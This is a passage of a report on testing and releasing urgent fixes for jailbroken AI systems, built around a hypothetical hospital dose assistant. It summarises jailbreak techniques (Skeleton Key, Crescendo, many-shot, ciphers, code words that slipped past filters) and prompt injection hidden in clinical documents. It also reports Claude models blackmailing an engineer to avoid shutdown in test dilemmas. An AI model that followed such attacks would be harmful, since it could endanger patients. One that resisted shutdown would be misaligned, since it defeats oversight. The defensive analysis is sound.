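Most of the evidence on how often fixes are faulty comes from ordinary software. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs that had reached users of four large operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial product. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the relevant source files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

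Security patches had a similar record in an older study. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, followed 136 publicly listed vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001. Vendors issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Three of the revised patches then needed another revision.

A much larger recent count gives far lower figures. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected 25,113 vulnerabilities in open-source software for which the US National Vulnerability Database linked to a patch. Of these, 641 (2.6%) had an incomplete fix and 119 (0.5%) had a fix that introduced a new bug. These are minimum figures, because the researchers looked for faulty fixes only where the database listed more than one patch for the same vulnerability. They would have missed a bad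 fix if a developer repaired it but nobody updated the database entry.

| Study | Share of fixes that went wrong | Best delay in the worked example with this q |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 14.8% to 24.4% incorrect | 2.4 to 3.4 days |
| Beattie and colleagues | 18% revised or withdrawn | 2.8 days |
| Qi and colleagues | About 3% incomplete or bug-introducing | 0 |

The table probably overstates the case for delay, since q should count only fixes that do serious new harm. An incomplete fix often leaves users about where they were before. Qi and colleagues describe one in which Linux developers added a check that a number in a file system was not too large. The program could read a very large number as negative, which let the number pass the check. A complete fix followed 18 days later. A jailbreak fix is incomplete in much the same way if it blocks "a specialist has approved this"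 but not "the consultant signed it off". Common causes of incomplete fixes include developers misreading the visible symptoms of a crash or overlooking similar modules, according to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025).

Another Linux fix from the same collection did create a new problem. Certain illegal device names could crash the system, so a developer added a check on names. But they misread the check's result, and the patched system rejected most valid names as well. The nearest equivalent in a language model is over-refusal.

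If a fix might be incomplete but is unlikely to do new harm, the company can release it early, as long as the hospital keeps its containment in place until testers have tried more variants of the attack. The danger is that the hospital will see the word "fixed" and lift the containment the same day.

Experience does not seem to remove the risk of a faulty fix. Yin and colleagues found that people who wrote or reviewed incorrect fixes usually lacked enough knowledge of the code. But when Qi and colleagues saw a first patch create a new vulnerability, its author was nearly always highly experienced, often a founder or core developer of the project. Both findings support having a second person who knows the affected part of the system review an urgent fix, however senior its author.

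### What medical device recalls add

In its 2002 guidance on software validation, FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the defect came from a change made after the product's first production and distribution. This seems to be a strong reason for caution.

This figure does not estimate q, because FDA started from failed products and looked back at the cause. Its analysis does not show how many changes went well. If manufacturers changed a typical device dozens of times after releasing it, changes could account for most recalls even if each change was quite safe. The figure is a good reason to test changes, but a manufacturer cannot use it to decide whether to test for two days or twenty.

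Few recalls of AI devices are recorded as caused by software changes, but this doesn't show that changes have become safe since the 1990s. (A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, as well as a removal from use.) In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 162 recalls by recorded cause and found 68 under software design and seven under software changes or change control. But a manufacturer can record a design mistake that arrived in an update as a design fault, and companies were still investigating the cause of another 37 recalls.

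How recalls are classified can change such figures a great deal. Software causes account for 46% of recalls in Chen and colleagues' data, but *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) attributes 85 of 113 recalls (75%) to software. Its examples include wrong medication doses and missing scans.

Problems with AI medical devices often appear early, but not within the few days that an urgent test might last. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that companies had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some several times. Of the 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for all devices that FDA had cleared by the same route. At the end of the study, 59% of the recalls were still open, though this does not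 necessarily mean that patients were still at risk. The study excluded software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, which may include many urgent fixes.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted each device once and found recalls for 43 of 903. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one, but much of this gap may have other causes. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. Problems with how people used a device were among those most strongly linked to recall, and a company testing software in its own office could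 easily miss them.

These studies support careful clinical testing before a product's first release. They provide little guidance on an urgent fix to a chatbot, because they track whole devices over years, and 692 of the 903 devices in Ren and colleagues' study were for radiology.

### How quickly people notice a bad fix

The value of d depends first on how long a fault goes unnoticed. In the data from Beattie and colleagues, the median time from a faulty patch's release to the first announcement of a problem was 17.5 days, the average was 64 days and the longest was 500 days. For 16 of the 20 faulty patches, vendors announced the problem and released a new patch at the same time.

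If a faulty fix to the dose assistant also went unnoticed for 17.5 days, the best delay in the worked example would rise from 3.0 to 6.5 days, and expected harm from 10 to 17 units. The company would gain more from noticing faults sooner. For example, having a pharmacist review a sample of answers each morning might bring d back down to three days, which would avoid most of the extra harm.

More recent open-source corrections seem faster. Qi and colleagues had dates for 97 of the fixes that introduced bugs. Developers published the last patch within a day of the first in 48 cases and within about a month in another 43. These intervals understate how long a faulty fix stays in use, because users still have to install the correction.

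Beattie and colleagues also offered a rule for system administrators deciding when to install a vendor's patch. An administrator should install it as soon as the expected cost of a bad patch has fallen to the expected cost of a break-in. If installation itself costs almost nothing, the rule becomes

p_fail(t) ≤ C · p_breach(t),

where p_fail is the chance that the patch will turn out to be bad, p_breach is the chance of a break-in without it, and C is the cost of recovering from a break-in divided by the cost of recovering from a bad patch. Because p_breach is hard to estimate, they suggested a practical alternative of patching after either 10 or 30 days, when the rate at which problems came to light had slowed noticeably.

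Total risk is lowest when one risk rises as fast as the other falls. Their rule instead picks the point where the two risks are equal, which can be a different day, so it doesn't in general minimise total risk as they say it does. In the worked example the difference is small, at 2.5 days against 3.0. With free containment, their rule would lead the company to release after 5.6 days instead of 7.6 and raise expected harm by about 16%.

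A more important difference is that their administrators were waiting for other people to discover faults. This depends on others going first, and the researchers noted in a footnote that if everyone followed their advice, "it would become much less effective". Waiting may not work at all for the dose assistant, because if only a handful of hospitals use it and all of them wait, nobody will discover the faults. The software company therefore has to look for them itself.

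Passive waiting is also slow. A median of 17.5 days corresponds to a k of roughly 0.04, less than a tenth of the rate in the worked example. With that k and faults that take 17.5 days to notice, the best delay is about 18 days and expected harm is about 87 units. Active testing at k = 0.5 would reduce the harm to 17 units.

Automated tools might raise k, but Qi and colleagues got poor results from the ones they tried. They trained seven specialised models to detect vulnerable code and tested whether they could tell an incomplete fix from a complete one. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 49%. The models often gave the same label to the code before any patch, after the first patch and after the last. The researchers left out general-purpose large language models, which might already have seen these public vulnerabilities in training, so the result gives little indication of what current AI systems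 could do.

### How quickly attackers arrive

The cost of delay depends partly on how soon attackers use a flaw after learning about it. Beattie and colleagues relied on research from around 2001 for this timing. One project put deliberately vulnerable computers on the internet and found that an older, unpatched system could be compromised within a few days. Another study found that attacks peaked long after vendors had released a patch, because so many administrators had not installed it. Harm from a flaw therefore tended to rise for some time and then fall, so a constant a simplifies the actual pattern.

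That evidence is 25 years old and should not determine deadlines today. CISA's three-day limit for the most dangerous software flaws is much shorter than the 10 or 30 days that Beattie and colleagues suggested, but it is a policy choice and does not measure how quickly attackers act.

A public jailbreak probably leaves developers even less time to test a fix than a public software flaw does. An attacker may need to write a working program to exploit an ordinary software flaw, but anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chat window. A software vendor may gain useful time by withholding the details of a flaw for a week, whereas a screenshot of a jailbreak shows everything needed to repeat it.

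Nurses trigger the dose assistant's flaw by accident and will keep doing so at about the same rate whether or not anyone publishes it, so it is fair to assume that a is constant. The hospital can estimate a from past conversations by counting how often the assistant gave a dose above the listed maximum and how often a nurse acted on that dose.

### The Abbott pacemaker update

A 2017 security update for heart pacemakers is a rare case in which a manufacturer published a fix's risks before release and its results afterwards. The pacemakers ran conventional software. Researchers had shown that someone nearby could send them commands by radio, which might have let an attacker change a pacemaker's settings or stop it from pacing the heart. The American Hospital Association (AHA) said 465,000 devices in US patients were affected, with no known harm from the flaw.

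The risk of waiting seemed low. According to ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a US government security notice, an attacker would need to be highly skilled and close to the patient. People had demonstrated the attack publicly, but the code for it was not publicly available.

Installing the fix had risks of its own. It took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode. From its experience with earlier updates, Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017) gave doctors these malfunction rates:

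- 0.161% of devices would fail to complete the update and reload their old software;
- 0.023% would lose their programmed settings;
- 0.003% would stop working completely.

The last figure is about one device in 33,000, so if doctors had updated all 465,000 US pacemakers, they could have expected about 14 to fail completely. The update would benefit a patient only if an attack over the device's remaining life was a greater danger than such a failure.

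Abbott advised doctors to discuss the update at the patient's next scheduled visit and to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker. It did not recommend an emergency campaign. It suggested updating patients who could not manage without a pacemaker at a site where staff could provide temporary pacing or replace the device. In the formula, a was low enough to allow a delay of months, and having a replacement ready reduced D.

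Two years later, Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported on about 406,000 updates to pacemakers and implanted defibrillators worldwide. Complications of any kind followed about 130 of the updates (0.032%), and most were discomfort from the backup pacing. The rate for pacemakers alone was 0.050%. About 0.004% of updates led to further surgery.

Updating more devices also revealed a rare fault. In some older defibrillator models, an existing hardware condition could leave the device stuck in backup mode after the update, and some patients had to have the device removed. Abbott put the rate at 0.0037% and was still awaiting approval for software that would prevent the fault. A trial on 1,000 devices would have had about a 96% chance of missing a problem that rare. Another week of testing would hardly have helped unless the testers had known to look for that hardware condition.

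Caution also left most devices exposed long after the fix was ready. Only about a quarter of active devices had received the update by September 2019. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a more encouraging study, in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit and none suffered a pacing failure.

### Speed, caution and language models

People who favour speed can point out that most fixes work. Even at the highest failure rate Yin and colleagues found, three-quarters of fixes were correct, and serious complications from Abbott's update were very rare. Each day of delay also prolongs the risk from the original problem, whereas a faulty fix is only a possibility. The argument is strongest when people are already being harmed and a company can quickly undo its fix. It is weak for pacemakers, where nobody had reported an attack and undoing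 a bad update might require surgery.

Vendors had to revise 18% of early security patches, and weeks often passed before anyone noticed a problem, but these figures don't justify testing for weeks by default. With the other inputs of the worked example, the best delay is less than four days for every published value of q. Changing d, the time people take to notice and withdraw a faulty fix, has a larger effect. Expected harm is 1.5 units if d is 6 hours, but 17 units if d is 17.5 days, even with the best choice of release date.

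Studies of software fixes are a reasonable guide to q if the company writes a filter in ordinary code that compares each dose with the drug list. They are a poor guide if it writes a new system prompt or retrains the model, because such a change can affect every task the assistant performs. The value of q may well be higher for these changes, but none of these studies measured it.

Withdrawal may be easier for a hosted language model than for most software in these studies. The software company can restore an old system prompt for every hospital within minutes, while Abbott's patients had to visit a clinic. But the fault may be harder to notice. A crashed computer is obvious, and a nurse will probably complain if the assistant refuses to answer. A fluent answer that gives a slightly low dose looks like any other, so d could still be long.

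Testing may also find common faults much faster than the worked example assumes, because a company can send a model thousands of questions in an hour. Other faults may appear only with wordings or combinations of tasks that no tester thinks of. If testing could never find half of the serious faults in the example, the best delay would fall from 3.0 days to 1.6, because testing would have less to find, but expected harm would rise from 10 units to about 16. The faults that testing could never find would cause 9 of those 16 units, and the company could reduce that harm only by limiting how many patients a faulty fix reaches or by withdrawing it sooner.

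## Choosing which part of the system to change

Where the software company puts its fix affects how likely the fix is to be faulty, how quickly someone can withdraw it, and how much of the hospital's validation evidence still applies. The table orders the options from the smallest change to the largest. The times cover making the change, not testing or approving it, and are rough estimates, except that one company has published its own timings for retraining a filter. Medical, banking and government rules may classify the same change differently.

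| Fix | Time to make | What it reaches | What it may break | How to undo it | Earlier evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account or tool | Minutes | One user or function | Work that relied on it | Restore access | Nearly all, for the remaining functions |
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Every answer | Any task, often through over-refusal | Restore the old text | Some, but every task needs rechecking |
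| Add or retrain a filter | Hours to about a day | The inputs or outputs it checks | Legitimate requests that resemble the attack | Switch it off or restore the old one | Most, if the filter only blocks |
| Fine-tune the model | Days to weeks | Every answer | Any task, including resistance to other attacks | Restore the old weights, if still available | Little |
| Replace the model | Weeks or longer | Every answer | Any task, and defences built for the old model | Restore the old model, if still available | Mainly evidence about the surrounding program |

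### Blocking an account or a tool

Suspending an account works when a few people cause the harm on purpose. OpenAI, for example, may suspend users who seek help with biological weapons. Suspension would not help with the dose assistant, because any nurse can trigger the flaw without meaning to.

Removing a tool can be more useful. Suppose customers learn they can talk a bank's assistant into refunding fees. If the bank removes the refund tool, the assistant may still promise a refund but cannot pay it. This also works against new wordings, because the bank doesn't have to recognise the attack.

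But a model may guess when a tool is missing. If the software company disconnected the drug list from the dose assistant, the model might answer from memory, which would be worse than the original flaw. The company would have to block dose answers as well.

### Editing the system prompt

The software company could add a sentence to the system prompt saying that a specialist's approval never changes the hospital's limits. This takes minutes and may stop the pharmacist's original attack, but it may fail in a long conversation.

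In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested safety instructions on a small openly available model, Qwen3.5-4B. In short conversations, the instructions worked about as well as the other defences they tried. They then inserted text from the online library Project Gutenberg between the system prompt and the attack. The longer the text, the less the instructions helped. With enough text, the model resisted attacks less well than it did with the same text and no safety instructions. The instructions also gave little protection against attacks spread over several messages.

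Much the same situation arises when a nurse asks about a dose after the assistant has fetched a long patient record. The biggest model in the study had only 8 billion weights, and larger models may follow distant instructions better. The software company should still test its new sentence with long records, not only with a question alone.

Any new prompt needs a fresh safety evaluation. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a way to shorten that work by comparing a model's answers with those of models already tested. This method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models fairly reliably with 50 prompts instead of 2,622. It could help a company decide which versions to examine first, but it cannot show that a particular dose attack no longer works.

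### Training a filter from one example

A filter that only blocks answers leaves the model and its prompt alone. Any answer that reaches the nurse is one that the old system could also have given, so the evidence about those answers still applies. The new risk is that the filter blocks an answer the nurse needs. (If the filter rewrites answers or asks the model to try again, the nurse may see text that nobody validated.)

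The idea of quickly training a filter against each new jailbreak comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that no defence would stop every attack, and asked how well a defence could adapt after someone had seen only a few successful ones. They used six types of attack:

- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting a request until it works;
- ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside another task, such as completing a table;
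- Skeleton Key, which tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing;
- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers;
- Crescendo, which leads a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic;
- Cipher, which encodes the request.

The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For each type of attack, the researchers had another language model summarise the strategy behind a successful example and write about 1,000 variants aimed at different harmful requests. They fed these variants, along with harmless messages, to five defences. The first generated text-matching rules. The second trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of each message. The third gave an existing filter model the most similar known attacks as examples, and the fourth retrained that filter model. The fifth added a protective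 instruction after the user's message.

Retraining the filter model worked best. After the researchers had seen one example of each type of attack, the success rate of new attacks of the same types fell by 99.6% on average. For altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the filter had trained on other codes, it fell by 93.6%. These reductions are relative, so an attack that had worked half the time would succeed in about 0.2% of attempts in its original form and 3.2% when altered.

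Across both kinds of test, the retrained filter let through about 12% of attacks when trained without variants and 1.3% when trained with them. The added instruction did better than retraining without variants, so it may be a reasonable stopgap while a company prepares its training examples.

Peng and colleagues found only a small rise in refusals of harmless requests, but they measured it on WildChat, a collection of general conversations with ChatGPT. They had also used harmless WildChat messages in training and set the filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged. Their result is therefore a poor guide to refusals in a hospital or bank. Harmless messages there can look much more like attacks, such as when a palliative-care nurse asks about a very high morphine dose or a fraud investigator asks how criminals launder money.

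Their best filter would have another problem in the hospital because it checks only what the user types. A nurse may truthfully write that a specialist has approved a higher dose, in the same words an attacker would use. A filter that checks the dose in the answer doesn't have to distinguish the nurse from the attacker.

The researchers also warned that rapid response may not be enough where a single harmful answer, such as a wrong opioid dose, can do substantial damage.

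### What has changed in deployed filters

Since 2024, developers have made filters cheaper to run and less likely to block harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. When a new threat appears, developers can revise the rules and generate new examples.

Attackers got around these filters by scattering a request through computer code or by having the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. The output filter checked the answer without the question, so it could miss what the words meant. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a filter that checks both together. They later added a first check that uses the model's internal activity and takes little compute. It passes only suspicious exchanges to a filter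 that takes more compute.

Anthropic ran the resulting system in the background on real traffic for a month. It flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the original filters. It cost about one-fortieth as much to run as the first filter that read question and answer together. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability.

These filters block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a subject unrelated to most people's questions. Every question a dose filter checks is about doses, so false alarms could be much more common. Cunningham and colleagues found that even their check of the model's internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate filter models did. The hospital's software company couldn't build such a check anyway, because it rents its model and can't see that activity.

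A developer can also choose how cautious to make a filter. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that a filter blocks to be sure of catching the dangerous ones. Anthropic widened this margin for its Claude Fable 5 model, accepting more false alarms. SecurityWeek reported that the filters are separate from the model, so getting past the model's own refusals does not switch them off.

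The best evidence on speed comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company whose customers include banks. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how it retrains a small filter for each new threat:

1. Staff spend about two hours confirming the threat and collecting at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples in five hours, half of them harmless. For a gambling threat, the harmless half includes requests for material that discourages gambling.
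3. Software checks the examples for three hours, keeping all those that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about.
4. Training takes six hours, or about 14 if the first result needs correction.

The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff had to take over the other, an attack in a language with little training text. People still confirm each threat, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system false examples.

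Retraining can also reduce false alarms. In a test of role-play requests, Sangfor's original filter wrongly flagged 67% of harmless messages. After the update for role-play attacks, it wrongly flagged 1.7%.

However, Sangfor tolerates some regressions. It scores each filter out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. A new version must score at least 95 on the new threat, but its score on any earlier threat may fall by up to five points. Its gambling update lowered the filter's score on one general safety test by four points, and the next update recovered most of them. A hospital might reasonably refuse an update that made the filter less accurate on overdoses.

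The dose assistant's maker can avoid this problem by adding a second filter instead of retraining the first. An answer then has to pass both, so nothing the old filter blocked can get through. But false alarms add up. If ten filters each wrongly blocked 1% of answers independently, together they would wrongly block about 9.6%. It makes sense to add a filter in an emergency and combine the filters later, when there is time to validate the result.

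Fast retraining also depends on someone noticing the threat. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that detects unfamiliar attacks itself and needed a median of only two training steps to adapt to them. When Ming and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misinformation, it never adapted, because the messages looked like ordinary traffic. The dose jailbreak looks ordinary too, and it took a pharmacist to recognise it. Sangfor's own system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would need changes before it could handle an attack that works towards a dose over several messages.

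### Why training on reported failures may hide the flaw

The AI developer could instead fine-tune the model, which changes its weights by training it further on chosen examples. This could make the model less likely to give an unsafe dose in the first place, but it could also change any of its other answers.

The side effects can include weaker safety. As a comparison, Lowet and Kurzeja trained adapters, which are small add-ons to a model, on documents about careful work with no ethical content, and the model became easier to jailbreak. Adapters they trained on failed and successful jailbreaks defended poorly against new jailbreaks.

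They had more success with adapters trained on ethical advice and stories, from which they subtracted the effect of the careful-work documents. These adapters resisted attacks over several messages much better than system prompts did. An operator can turn an adapter's strength up or down, or remove it, without changing the original weights. But at normal strength, refusals of harmless test requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, and the model became worse at coding and using tools. That would be a serious problem for a dose assistant that relies on tools to fetch a patient's weight and kidney function.

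*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on a known failure can improve a test score without fixing the broader problem. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in them. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the model also explained its ethical reasons in the examples, and to about 1% with almost three times as much training text.

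Yet this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. The researchers considered it risky because a developer who trains on cases like the test can no longer rely on that test to detect the problem, much of which remains.

The researchers got the same improvement on the test with a quite different set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. This set contained 28 times less text, and the model trained on it also did better in the audits. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training.

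This evidence concerns a model's general conduct, and Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak. The AI developer therefore needs to find out how narrow the dose flaw is. If the model gives in only when someone mentions a specialist's approval, training on that claim may be enough. If it gives in to any claim of authority or urgency, the same training would leave it vulnerable to a user who says the pharmacy system is down.

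Peng and colleagues' filters often stopped altered attacks, which is more encouraging. But a filter only has to decide whether to block a message, and the altered attacks were still of types it had seen. The AI developer can check for a hidden flaw by leaving some kinds of false claim out of the training examples and using them only in tests.

### Replacing the model

A newer model may resist the dose attack, but it has its own weaknesses. SC Media reported that at least three research groups said they had jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-5 within a day of its release. OpenAI said testers had already spent about 5,000 hours attacking the model.

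Replacing the model can also weaken defences that worked before. Helm and colleagues found that a protective prompt written for one model works best on models that behave similarly, and that similar behaviour was a better guide than a shared manufacturer. A filter that reads a model's internal activity would need retraining for the new model. For the dose assistant, the hospital would have to validate nearly all the clinical answers again, so replacing the model is a poor emergency fix unless the old one can't be made safe.

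### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev about the limits of guardrails, the rules and filters that keep an AI system within a policy. Vassilev adapted the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a checker C that returns 1 only when it is given a true statement T and a valid proof p of it. The central theorem says that for any such checker there is a true statement for which

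C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The checker cannot verify every truth. The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids. Suppose that for every n, the checker could verify at least one such statement. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found a verified statement, and output its x. The search program's length grows only with the logarithm of n, so for a large n the program is shorter than n. It would have output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction.

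Vassilev infers that some prompts will evade any policy or, as NIST put it in its announcement, that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial ...". The theorem does not prove this, because the unverifiable statement is about the length of the programs that can output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is forbidden or would get past a filter. A filter that blocked every message would let no attack through, though it would be useless. A second theorem covers prompts of limited length. Someone could in principle list them all, but Vassilev points out that there are far too many to test.

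A patch blocks a class of attacks but doesn't solve the whole problem. This conclusion has good support even without the theorem. Sangfor encountered 15 new threats in about two months, and Anthropic's testers still found a hole in a filter that had gone through several generations. The record of a fix should therefore name the class, for example "false claims of a specialist's approval, in English, in a single message", rather than just list the jailbreak as fixed.

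Patching is still worthwhile. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and that new rules can defeat old attacks. NIST advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. OpenAI describes working this way with the UK's AI Security Institute, which attacked prototype safeguards, waited for OpenAI to strengthen them and attacked again.

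### A filter now and a model change later

For the dose assistant, the software company should first add a filter written in ordinary code. The surrounding program would require the model to put each drug's name, dose, unit and frequency in separate fields. The filter would compare these with the hospital's drug list and hold any dose above the maximum until a pharmacist had checked it. It would also hold any answer whose dose it could not read. Sending held answers to a pharmacist, instead of refusing outright, means palliative-care patients can still get the high doses they need.

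This filter can catch a dose above the limit without recognising a jailbreak, whether the nurse mentioned a specialist, switched languages or spread the question over six messages. It has to check chart summaries and anywhere else a dose could appear. It will not catch a dose that is within the limit but wrong for the patient. The new fields may also change how the model answers, so the company has to recheck its answers to dose questions. The company should leave the rest of the system prompt unchanged, because another safety instruction would add little protection and put more of the earlier evidence in doubt.

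Few flaws can be checked for this exactly. A list of maximum values won't catch misleading investment advice from a bank's assistant, for example. The bank would probably need human review of the most important advice and a trained filter like Sangfor's, which would miss some cases and raise some false alarms.

Meanwhile, the software company can send the original attack and its variants to the AI developer, who can train the model on the broader principle that a claim made in conversation does not override the hospital's limits. The hospital can then validate the new version on a normal schedule, with the filter still in place. A better model would leave pharmacists fewer doses to check, and might also correct unsafe explanations that a comparison of numbers cannot catch.

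## Testing an urgent fix in hours or days

The software company has now built its dose filter. The best length of testing depends on the harm of waiting, but even a four-hour test can give rough answers to four questions:

1. Does the pharmacist's original attack still put an unsafe dose on a nurse's screen?
2. Do variants of that attack?
3. Does the assistant still do the work the hospital validated it for?
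4. Does it still answer legitimate requests, especially those that resemble the attack?

The company needs all four answers because a filter could pass the first two tests by blocking everything, or the other two by doing nothing. It should also write down the pass marks before seeing any results, since people in a hurry can convince themselves that a poor score is good enough.

Testers should test the whole assistant as the hospital uses it, including its system prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, updates to nearly every model family lost far more correct judgements under one prompt than under another. A supplier's test results are therefore a weak guide if the supplier used a different prompt from the hospital's.

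Most of the test questions should exist before anyone finds a flaw. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a "frozen regression suite", a small, fixed set of test cases covering the main tasks and past failures. The company reruns it after any change to the model, the prompts or how the system searches documents. Testers ignore differences in wording and look for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal. The dose assistant's suite might hold 200 common questions and every jailbreak staff have reported.

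### What a series of clean runs proves

Suppose testers repeat the original attack n times and never see an unsafe dose. If the attack still worked with probability p on each try, the chance of n clean runs would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If an attack never works in n test runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. After only ten, it is about 26%. If the attack works once in 300 runs, the bound rises to about 1.6%, but the engineers also get an example to study, which is more useful than the statistic.

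Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often people trigger the flaw. If nurses across all the hospitals type such a sentence a total of 20 times a day, that rate would let through an unsafe dose about once every five days.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If testers repeat 30 wordings ten times each, they learn how much the model's responses to those wordings vary, but the bound for untested wordings may be closer to 3/30, or 10%. Testers need new wordings to find gaps in the fix that the first 30 missed.

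The assumption fails completely for deliberate attackers, because they keep trying and need to succeed only once. If an attack works 0.1% of the time, a script that tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success. Attackers also learn from each refusal and move toward requests the fix doesn't cover. The 3/n bound therefore suits nurses who trigger the flaw by accident, provided testers copy realistic wordings from past conversations. To test the fix against attackers, the company has to ask a few skilled people who know how it works to try to break it, and record how many hours they spend.

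### Writing variants of the attack

Peng and colleagues provide a useful template for testing a fix against variants of an attack. They used one set of harmful requests to train their defences, a second to test them against attacks they had seen, and a third to test them against altered attacks. The alterations included misspelling sensitive words, translating some words, inserting random characters and telling the model to begin its answer with "Understood". After a single example of each attack, text-matching rules cut the success of the attacks they had seen more than fifteen-fold, but they did markedly worse against altered ones. A company that retested only the reported attack would have rated those rules among the best defences.

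After each repair, the dose assistant's testers need fresh variants, because engineers may have fitted the fix to the old ones.

Testers can vary the attack by moving the false claim of a specialist's approval into a document that the assistant reads. This is a form of prompt injection, which *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes as input that a model interprets as instructions rather than data. A user may type the instructions, or they may arrive indirectly, for example in a referral letter. Staff may not be able to see them, because they can be hidden in places such as invisible characters, white space, file metadata and images, according to *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*.

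Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested such attacks by simulating 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials overall and in 91.7% of the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending drugs such as thalidomide in pregnancy. Newer models may resist better, but testers should still plant hidden instructions in a few test records. The dose filter would miss an instruction to use the wrong body weight if the resulting dose stayed under the listed maximum.

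### Why one passing run overstates reliability

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The tasks came in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four prompts in a family.

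These models had the ability, since they scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but they didn't succeed every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The 86% doesn't predict how the dose assistant will perform, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a text-based assistant doesn't need. But the same arithmetic applies to doses. If an assistant answers a question correctly 97% of the time, and each try is independent, it will be right four times in a row 89% of the time and 20 times in a row only 54% of the time. A busy ward could easily ask about one common drug 20 times in a week.

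Testers should ask the model about each of the most dangerous drugs in several wordings, repeat each wording several times, and pass the model on that drug only if every answer is safe.

### Answers that get worse while the average improves

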